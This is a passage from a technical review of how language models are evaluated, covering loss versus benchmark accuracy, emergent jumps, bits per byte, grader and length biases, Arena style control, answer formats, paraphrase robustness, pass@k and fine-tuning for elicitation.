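*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) also provides a direct counterexample, from models trained repeatedly on a fixed pool of text. Some runs used a method called DiLoCo, in which several copies of the model trained separately for 32 steps at a time before the program combined their changes. The table shows the longest comparison, in which every run took 5,722 steps.

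| Training method | Loss | HellaSwag accuracy | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batches of 512 | 3.091 | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Ordinary, batches of 1,024 | 3.122 | 43.2% | 45.6% |
| DiLoCo, batches of 1,024 | 3.128 | 45.8% | 47.0% |

On HellaSwag, the ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by loss. Min calls this one of the few settings where the two consistently led to different conclusions, and describes the method as promising but not yet conclusive. Loss therefore seems to be a good guide to task performance when the losses differ a lot, but a poor one for choosing between training methods whose losses differ by 1%.

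### Sudden jumps in ability

Some of the irregular curves come from the way a test turns probabilities into scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. Gadre and colleagues restate their simplest example, in which a model has to produce an answer of $\ell$ tokens exactly. If its loss on each token of the answer is $L$, its chance of success is about

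$$e^{-\ell L}.$$

The table shows this for answers of different lengths.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | 1-token answer | 5-token answer | 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% | 3% | under 0.001% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 70% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

On a test of 200 questions with 20-token answers, a model would most likely score zero in both of the first two rows, even though it improves considerably between them. Then the score rises from 12% to 82% while the probability of each token rises by only 0.09. Multiple-choice tests have a threshold too, because accuracy changes only when the correct option overtakes the most probable wrong one, as in the Canberra example with greedy decoding.

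Du and colleagues tested whether smoother metrics would remove the jumps in their data. Four of their 12 tasks stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2. These were two sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, and two sets of school mathematics problems, one in each language. For the exam questions, they replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option. This probability also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2 and then rose.

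They also tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities given to all four options, so lower is better. The score improved before the threshold, but up to a point a model can improve its score without getting any better at identifying correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. The models' scores did not fall below 0.75 before the threshold.

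The metric therefore can't be the whole explanation for exam questions. But Du and colleagues tried the smoother metrics only on the exams, so the metric may still explain the jump in mathematics, where a model has to complete several steps and match the final answer exactly. The loss threshold of 2.2 has no general meaning, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

### Bits per byte on a reference answer

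Small models score close to zero on many programming and mathematics tests, so researchers who want to learn something from them often measure how well they predict a reference answer, meaning a correct answer that comes with the test. The usual unit is bits per byte:

$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{-\log_2 p(\text{reference answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}.$$

Dividing a model's total loss by the number of bytes, instead of tokens, makes models with different tokenizers comparable. In plain English text, each letter or space takes one byte. Suppose two models each give a 20-byte answer a probability of $2^{-30}$. If one splits the answer into four tokens and the other into eight, their losses per token are 5.2 and 2.6 nats, so the second looks twice as good, but both have a loss of 1.5 bits per byte.

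Qin and colleagues used this measure for mathematics, trivia and programming problems, and the results from all their training methods again fell on a single curve. Min found that bits per byte usually gave smoother trends than accuracy did. Where the trend was smooth, the batch size with the best bits per byte was about the same as the one with the lowest loss on ordinary text.

But bits per byte can improve when accuracy doesn't, because it ignores the wrong answers. If the probability of Canberra rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while Sydney falls from 0.70 to 0.55, bits per byte over the eight letters of "Canberra" improves from 0.22 to 0.14, but greedy decoding still outputs Sydney. Bits per byte can also improve when a model has only learned the style of the answers. A model that gets better at the wording of school science will assign a higher probability to the correct option, but also to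 most of the wrong ones.

This probably explains why Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw smooth curves where Du and colleagues saw thresholds. In the first study, a Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, but its loss on the correct answers still fell along the expected curve. Du and colleagues' measures compare the correct option with the incorrect ones, so a general improvement in predicting wording doesn't raise them.

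Like BLEU, bits per byte penalises a model for favouring a correct solution that differs from the reference. In Min's longest comparison, the ordinary run with the lowest loss had slightly better bits per byte on HellaSwag than the DiLoCo run (0.898 against 0.903), but its accuracy was five points lower. Bits per byte is useful for tracking progress before a model can solve any problems, but it still measures plausibility, even though the text being scored is correct.

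### Learning the shape of the curve

If tasks follow many different curves, researchers can learn the curves from examples instead of choosing a formula. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the published records of 144 pretraining runs, covering six model sizes and 24 training corpora. For a new run, the network uses the task scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the language model gives to each of 256,000 words of ordinary text, to forecast the scores for the rest of the run.

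Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts of accuracy were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic scaling law, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to score, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss rather than a forecast. The network also correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic law.

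The comparison isn't entirely even, because the network is given early scores from the run in question and the logistic law isn't. The logistic law also uses one curve per task for all 24 corpora, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues had shown that the curve changes with the corpus. In Hu and colleagues' breakdown, about 90% of the gain came from using the early scores with a flexible model, and the other 10% came from the probabilities of individual words. Adding the average loss to the early scores gave no benefit.

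That last result suggests that a developer who can measure a task directly, even early in training, should do so. The loss can still be informative, since a model's early scores already reflect much of the same information. In all 66 tasks the model picks an answer, so it is still unknown whether the method would work when a model has to write a program or a long solution.

### What happens after fine-tuning

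All these results are for base models. Two base models with the same loss can respond differently to post-training, and sometimes a model with a higher loss ends up better than one with a lower loss.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) studies weight decay, a routine optimiser setting that shrinks every parameter at each training step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a number $\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual $\lambda$ of 0.1, the shrinkage is 0.01% per step. The researchers pretrained models that differed only in $\lambda$, then fine-tuned each on the same tasks.

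In one group, each model had a billion parameters and was trained on 140 tokens per parameter. The usual value of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, while values of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064. After fine-tuning on worked reasoning problems, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 both did noticeably better than the model trained with 0.1. The gap between the lowest and highest losses is not small, with perplexities of 13.6 and 15.0.

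In four of the five groups of models that Han and colleagues tested, the $\lambda$ that gave the lowest pretraining loss was lower than the one that gave the best results after fine-tuning. In the fifth group, which had the largest models (4 billion parameters), the same value was best for both. Lower loss still tended to go with better results after fine-tuning, but each group had ten models or fewer, so the correlations are only suggestive. Han and colleagues accept that for very large models trained for very long, a much lower loss may matter more than the adaptability gained from a higher $\lambda$.

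More pretraining can have a similar drawback. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following them than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests such as ARC. It performed roughly as well as a copy trained on half as much text.

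Those copies came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, which could have affected the result. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models from scratch on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the finished models' parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. With longer training, perplexity after the noise first fell, because the models improved, and later rose, because they became fragile faster than they improved. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Gentler fine-tuning did less damage but also limited how much the model could learn.

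The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger models may not have been trained long enough for the effect to begin.

Neither study contradicts the finding that base models with equal loss have equal scores. The loss is measured before fine-tuning changes a model's parameters. How much the model then gains or forgets depends on how it responds to those changes, which the loss doesn't measure. To choose between base models that will go through post-training, a developer would have to fine-tune each candidate, at least briefly, and test the results.

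## Why do fluent answers pass for correct ones?

A reader who can't check an answer has to judge it by other signs, such as how well it is written. With human writers this works fairly well. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, explain that people draw on their knowledge, reasoning and goals when they make sentences, so we are used to treating good language as evidence of good thinking. This habit can mislead us, as it did when people credited even Eliza, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, with intelligence.

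Suppose that people who understand contract law explain it fluently 90% of the time, and people who don't understand it do so 15% of the time. If half of all writers understand the subject, the author of a fluent explanation has an 86% chance of understanding it. Suppose also that a language model writes fluently in 99% of its correct explanations and 97% of its wrong ones. If half of its explanations are correct, a fluent one has a 50.5% chance of being correct. The reader learns almost nothing from the model's fluency here, and its past record on contract law would be a much better guide.

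Fluency is easy to learn in pretraining because almost every sentence in the training text follows the rules of grammar, while only a few mention any particular fact. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tested ten copies of the open model OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in pretraining. The model began to write well-formed prose after 5 billion to 13 billion tokens, at most about 0.3% of the 4 trillion in the main run. Its scores on science questions, common-sense tests and school mathematics kept rising after that, so for nearly all of its training the model wrote grammatical text while it was still learning facts and arithmetic.

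Mohsin and colleagues go further and write that likelihood training rewards local coherence, not logical entailment. That claim is too strong, because following the logic also lowers the loss, as in the geometry proof with a missing token. But a model can write coherent text long before it can follow a proof.

### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald and colleagues divide language skill into two kinds. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as the rule that makes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" right and "is asleep" wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a story and understanding other people. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shows formal but not functional competence, because it is grammatical but false.

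"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" argues that next-token prediction is enough for formal competence in English (knowing the language's rules and patterns) but not necessarily for functional competence (using language to do things in the world), which often needs further training. The distinction is based on neuroscience. The brain regions that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic, logic or computer code, and some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still play chess and do arithmetic.

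Leivada, Dentella and Murphy reject the claim that models have formal competence in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023), and say that the distinction between formal and functional competence needs more justification. In their examples, ChatGPT misses agreement errors in some sentences and produces explanations for its judgments that no person would give. They also argue that brain damage can separate two abilities that develop and work together in healthy people.

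The ChatGPT examples are weak evidence about grammar because they test whether a model can discuss a sentence. Another test is whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a similar ungrammatical one. Mahowald and colleagues cite a model trained on about as many words as a child hears, which did this for 86% of pairs in a standard test, compared with 89% for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a single success or failure can't establish whether a model has an ability.

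Evidence from inside models is mixed on whether they handle formal and functional language tasks separately. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for the small part of the network that is enough to perform each of ten tasks. The parts for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with one another, so the models had no single language region like the one that Mahowald and colleagues describe in the brain. However, a part that handled one formal task did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

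Readers can judge answers without settling this dispute. *Large Language Models* (2023) calls the distinction useful whether or not one accepts its basis in the brain, and text can clearly be well formed and wrong. The description of functional competence as patchy has become less accurate, since Hanna and colleagues noted in 2025 that post-training had markedly improved reasoning.

### Models that copied ChatGPT's style

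In early 2023 many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and several reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models (1.5 to 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

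For the human ratings, 71 crowd workers compared ChatGPT's answers with an imitation model's on 255 new prompts. The two answers appeared in random order, without the models' names. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the better answer or calling them equal, and the majority decided. About 70% of the imitation model's answers were rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

However, training on the conversations did not improve scores on tests with fixed answers, and sometimes lowered them. These tests covered exam questions, programming problems and factual questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. ChatGPT answered 31% of them correctly.

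| Model | Before imitation | After ChatGPT conversations | After 6,000 short factual answers from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Imitation changed the style of the answers. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the base model also wrote one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself included a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to between 98% and 99%. One imitation model explained a machine-learning algorithm in the same format as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but its explanation was completely inaccurate.

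Gudibande and colleagues conclude that workers without expertise or much time missed the errors. This is plausible, but the main figures don't measure it directly. The workers rated answers to different questions from those in the benchmarks, and the researchers removed coding prompts from the human ratings because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. The 70% also includes ties. Some of the approval was deserved, since the imitation models stayed on task while the base models often failed to follow instructions.

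The knowledge scores have a similar weakness. Natural Questions requires an exact match, so the format of the answers may explain part of both the fall from 20 to 15 and the gain from short factual answers. Still, nothing in the benchmarks suggests that the models came close to ChatGPT's general knowledge, although the ratings alone would have implied that they did.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

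A correct definition can mislead a reader in the same way a confident tone can. The web contains many definitions of a haiku, so a model can learn to define a haiku without learning to count syllables.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of why exams designed for people may not show whether a model understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every example wrong in the same way. The paper uses the term "keystone" for a smallest set of questions that only a person who understands the concept could answer correctly. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail on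 other questions about the same concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin story.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to classify examples of the same concepts, write their own examples and edit given ones. For each task the paper reports a "potemkin rate", which covers only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

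| Task | Reported rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row is scaled differently because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no classifications right. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate there, so 1 means no better than guessing. Another version of their paper gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the rates for the seven models are the same in both versions and average 0.55.

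The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that doubling makes the numbers look worse and harder to interpret. That is fair for classification, where readers could easily mistake "0.55" for the share of wrong answers. But the paper doubled only the classification column, and the post halves all three, which makes the errors in writing and editing look half as common as they were.

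Its other objections are stronger. Students also memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The paper gives examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but it doesn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues did require some correct classifications as well as a definition in one test, but performance on further questions improved only modestly.

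Some of the failures may not come from misunderstanding the concept. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completes a poem with "soft" where it needs a rhyme for "out". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes models' mistakes in counting letters to tokens. Tokens don't directly show how words sound either, which could explain bad rhymes and miscounted syllables, but is a poor explanation for errors in game theory.

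A second procedure needs no human labels. After answering an exam question correctly, a model writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers in a separate query. The researchers also had the models write and grade slightly wrong answers, to catch models that approve everything. The models' grades disagreed with the intended result 31% of the time. The paper doubles this rate too and reports 0.62 as a lower bound, so the figure doesn't mean that models misunderstood at least 62% of the questions.

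In a related test, models judged whether their own examples fitted a concept. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases, and those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2%. In the exam procedure, however, o3-mini's answers were inconsistent more often than GPT-4o's, 33% against 23%. Because the two self-consistency tests rank these models in opposite orders, they can't both be good measures of general understanding.

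The gap between stating and applying a principle seems to shrink in stronger models. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) attributes the gap to an architectural limit of language models. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test with 400 scenarios about human rights, all 15 models scored higher for comprehending a situation than for reasoning about what it permits. Reasoning scores were 24% lower on average and 28% to 37% lower for the four weakest models, but only 5% lower for GPT-6.1-sol. The reasoning task may be harder, or the judge may grade it more strictly. Either way, a fixed architectural limit doesn't explain why the gap varies so much between models.

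### What graders reward

Many tasks have no exact answer to match, so developers ask people or other language models to grade the responses. Both kinds of grader tend to favour longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares models that converse in speech, measured a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in model judges. A longer answer can be better, and these figures don't separate the effect of length from that of any extra content.

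*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) summarises earlier measurements of model judges, which found a bias of 10% to 20% towards longer answers, 5% to 15% towards answers in a particular position (first or second), and 10% to 25% towards answers from the judge's own model family. Judges also reward a confident tone when the content is wrong, but the summary lists the size of this bias only as "variable". *BiasScope* (2026) describes a related bias towards phrases such as "studies show", and another towards answers with correct conclusions but faulty reasoning. There is less evidence about confidence than about length, which is easy to count. Separately, exams that don't penalise guessing encourage confident answers.

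Formatting matters too, though perhaps less than length. *WorldPM* (2025) found that controlling for length had more influence than controlling for markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. But judges can vary widely, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style biases from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction. It also found that the bias towards length depends on the model family, so a correction tuned for one company's model may not suit another's.

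Developers often defend using language models as judges by pointing to their agreement with people. In an early test, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Such agreement can't reveal a bias that people and the model share. When Gudibande and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat the crowd workers' comparisons, it showed the same trends, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

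### Correcting a ranking for style

The best-known ranking by human votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$. Style control adds a term for how the two answers look:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z)}}.$$

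Here $z$ lists the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold passages, and $\gamma$ lists how much each difference sways voters. The program estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together from all the votes. For length, Arena divides the difference by the total length of both answers, so 20 extra tokens make a much larger difference in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one.

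Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which is a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. Suppose also that A's answers are always longer, and that votes on other models show that answers longer by that much win 60% of the time between otherwise equal models. The correction then removes the whole lead. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes when the answers don't differ in style.

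LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the correction changed the ranking. Style control has been Arena's default since May 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

The estimated effect of length varies with the voters and the prompts. Arena's published coefficient is 0.249. *RSI Arena* estimated 0.169 from its first set of votes, with an interval that includes zero (−0.036 to 0.370). Its estimate from the second set was 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559). For code, *Copilot Arena* (2025) found a coefficient of 0.21, but controlling for style barely changed the models' tiers. A preference for length affects a ranking only if some models consistently write longer answers than others.

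Style control corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* controlled for emoji and positive or negative tone as well as the usual features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick moved down and Claude 3.7 moved up. The earlier correction had therefore left some of the effect of style in the ratings. Confidence, an expert manner and invented references could have similar effects.

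Adjusting for length can also remove credit that a model has earned. If thorough answers are longer and voters prefer them for their thoroughness, the regression attributes part of that preference to length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes in the French Compar:IA arena, estimates the effects of presentation after allowing for stable differences between models. This helps, but the same model may also write longer answers when it has more relevant information to include. The study describes the corrected rating as a remaining preference that "should not be read as pure skill".

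The correction doesn't help when a false answer looks exactly like a true one. If both have the same length and layout, $z$ is zero and the formula depends on votes alone. Voters who can't tell which answer is true will split evenly or follow some feature that nobody has measured. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of their preference more precise, but not a better measure of correctness.

Asking a grader to check a specific claimed error may work better than asking which answer it prefers. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on critiques matched GPT-5.4's 95.3% of the time. Because GPT-5.4's verdicts were the standard, an error that both models made would count as a success. A unit test or a stored answer, where one exists, avoids that problem.

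## How can a test separate what a model can do from what it tends to write?

A unit test or a stored answer can show whether one response is right, but not whether the model could have given a better response to a different prompt. Bringing out an ability that a model already has is called elicitation, and the methods range from relabelling the options in a quiz to reading the network's internal activity. Success after heavy intervention is weaker evidence of what ordinary users will see, but failure after it is stronger evidence that the ability is missing.

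### Letters or full answers

The smallest change a tester can make is to the answer format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school science question about what Earth's core is mainly made of, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D and the model predicts a letter. In the full-answer format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to "basalt", "iron" and so on. Unlike bits per byte, both formats compare the right option with wrong ones.

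Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models in both formats. On the hard science questions of ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models did little better than chance with letters but clearly better than chance with full answers. They had learned some of the science but couldn't yet match an answer to its letter. One model, OLMo-7B-0424, stayed at chance on the letter version of the MMLU exam questions for its first 400 billion or so training tokens, while its full-answer score was already well above chance. A late jump in letter scores could partly explain the thresholds Du and colleagues saw on exam questions, if their models had to answer with letters.

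In strong models the advantage reverses. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with full answers, so it made nearly five times as many errors with full answers. The full-answer format doesn't show a model the options side by side, so it can't compare them or interpret "none of the above". Its score also drops when the right answer has an unusual wording, like "Whirlpool bath".

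A score well above chance in either format is therefore evidence of knowledge, but a chance-level score with letters is little evidence that a small base model lacks it. Differences in format also make published scores hard to compare. Llama-3 8B scores 60.2% on ARC-Challenge on one public leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation, both described as using 25 worked examples.

Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) did so for most of its multiple-choice tests, and used only the letter format for MMLU and some others because all the relevant models scored higher that way. Keeping the better score slightly rewards luck. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that guessed in both formats would average 25.8% instead of 25%.

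### Examples, experts and vague requests

A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the question, so that the right answer becomes the natural continuation. The effect varies by task and can be large. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words, varying the instructions and the number of examples. The model was up to four times as accurate with the best prompt as with the worst. Lucky guesses would not produce many correct opposites, so the best score is the better guide to what the model can do.

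A model can also learn something new from the examples in a prompt. Three decoded messages in an invented cipher, for instance, might be enough for it to work out the rule. Success would then show that the model can learn the rule from a prompt, which is different from already knowing it. By contrast, the prompt "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" doesn't contain "Tokyo", so a model that completes it correctly must have learned the fact earlier.

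A tester can also tell the model that an expert is answering. This should help when the model would otherwise imitate a mediocre author, as the chess model did after random openings. But prompting is a weaker tool than changing the model's internal activity, and the comment asking Codex for correct code made little difference. If an expert prompt fails, the model may lack the skill, or it may have given the description little weight as evidence about the author.

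Some prompts don't say clearly which task the user wants. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify the task, separately from whether they could carry it out. A simulated user might open with "I need something to keep him busy" when the real aim was to buy a particular toy excavator. The model could ask questions, and the researchers then checked which of 15 candidate tasks it ranked first. Averaged over 14 models, the right task came first 22% of the time for shopping, 28% for professional work and 32% for coding. People ranked the right task first 48% of the time.

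When the shopping requests were fully specified, the same models scored between 81% and 88%. A test made of vague requests would badly underestimate their ability to find a product. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so they might have identified more of the tasks with more reasoning.

### The same question in other words

If wording matters this much, one prompt per question is a small sample. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question from four benchmarks, two factual and two mathematical. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed any that changed the meaning. Human reviewers judged the two versions equivalent in 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs. Decoding was deterministic, so random sampling can't explain the differences between answers.

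Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time with the original wording and 75.1% of the time by majority vote over all the wordings. Yet the grade of its original answer differed from the majority grade on 9% of the questions, and grades varied across wordings on 21%. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average.

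Faghih and colleagues therefore also report an "any" score, which counts a question if the model gets it right under at least one wording, and an "all" score, which counts it only if the model gets it right under every wording. They treat the "any" score as a rough upper limit on what the model knows and the "all" score as a measure of what it knows reliably. In some cases, a model answered an extra 30% of the questions correctly under at least one wording. The gap between the two scores was widest for models with moderate accuracy.

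An invented example shows why both scores are useful. Suppose one model answers 80% of questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none. A second model has an 80% chance of being right on each wording of every question, independently of the others. Both average 80% accuracy. With six wordings, the first model scores 80% on both "any" (at least one wording right) and "all" (every wording right), while the second scores 99.99% on "any" and 26% on "all". The gap between the second model's scores grows with every wording added, so models need to be compared on the same number of wordings.

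The study found that the original and majority grades differed on up to 23% of questions, but not every mismatch involved a correct answer. On the factual tests, an answer could be right, wrong or not attempted, and a switch between the last two counted as a mismatch. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% but was right on only 1.1% of the original questions and 0.6% by majority vote, so nearly all of its mismatches must have been between wrong answers and no answer.

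The same distinction matters for the proposed remedy, which has the model paraphrase the question before answering. The table shows how this changed four models' answers on part of SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
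| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Six of the seven models gave more right answers with paraphrasing, and Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that it recovers knowledge. But paraphrasing mostly made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer more often, and the share of attempted questions it got right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's small gain is more convincing because its wrong answers barely increased.

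### Counting successes in repeated samples

Repeated sampling leaves the prompt alone and asks whether the model ever gets there. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Running k samples once gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number, n, and counted the correct ones, c. Their estimate for each problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

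Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick only wrong ones. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of k contains no correct sample.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five samples and 56 ways to pick five wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Pass@1 is 2/10, or 0.2.

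Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which gives 0.67 here, produces a biased estimate. If a model's true success rate is 0.2, its true pass@5 is 0.67. Over many repetitions with ten samples each, the simpler formula averages 0.59, because runs with few successes lower the average more than runs with many successes raise it. The estimator above averages 0.67, though it can be well off in any one run. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to reduce this noise.

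The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. But pass@k depends on having some way to recognise the correct sample, which for Codex was the unit tests. A version with further fine-tuning solved 77.5% of the problems when the tests picked from 100 samples, but only 44.5% when the sample with the highest average log probability per token was chosen instead. A user without tests would have seen a result closer to the lower figure.

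Pass@k also rewards guessing. The table shows what a program that picks among four options at random would score.

| Samples per question | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 94% |

Random guessing gives a pass@10 of about 94% on a four-option quiz, so that score is no evidence of knowledge. The same score would be impressive on programming problems, because random text almost never passes unit tests unless the tests are weak. For multiple-choice questions, it is better to measure how often the model gives each answer. If 40 of 100 samples give the right option, that is well above the 25 expected from guessing. The tester should also shuffle the options, because a model that always picks "B" would otherwise be correct in every sample on questions whose answer is B.

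Failures are easier to interpret, within limits. A model with a 1.5% chance of success per sample would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time, so 200 failures suggest a success rate below roughly 1.5%. They don't show that the rate is zero, or that it would stay as low under another prompt.

### Light fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it can reveal an ability that no prompt has revealed, but it can also add a new one. The Codex study's definition of "capable" allows fine-tuning as long as it uses much less data than pretraining and doesn't add new abilities. However, a tester can't determine from the amount of data alone whether fine-tuning added an ability.

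Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex further on correct, self-contained functions, the kind of program the test asks for. The share of problems it solved with one sample rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. Codex could already solve 70.2% of the problems within 100 samples, so much of the gain could have come from making solutions it already produced more likely. Some of the gain may have been new skill, since the share solved within 100 samples also rose, to 77.5%.

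This distinction is easier to test for facts than for skills. If the training examples cover only other countries' capitals, they can't teach the model that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If its score on Australia still rises, the model had already stored the answer or has become better at guessing. For a skill such as sorting in reverse order, any example may teach the rule. One useful check is to give the same examples to a model without the relevant pretraining. Another is to measure how the score grows with the number of examples. A jump after a few dozen, followed by a plateau, suggests that the model mostly needed to learn what kind of answer the test required.

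If a model still fails a task after fine-tuning, it probably lacks the skill. A failed prompt alone is weaker evidence of this. But the fine-tuning may have used too few examples, or a learning rate so high that it damaged what the model knew.

### Knowledge a model does not state

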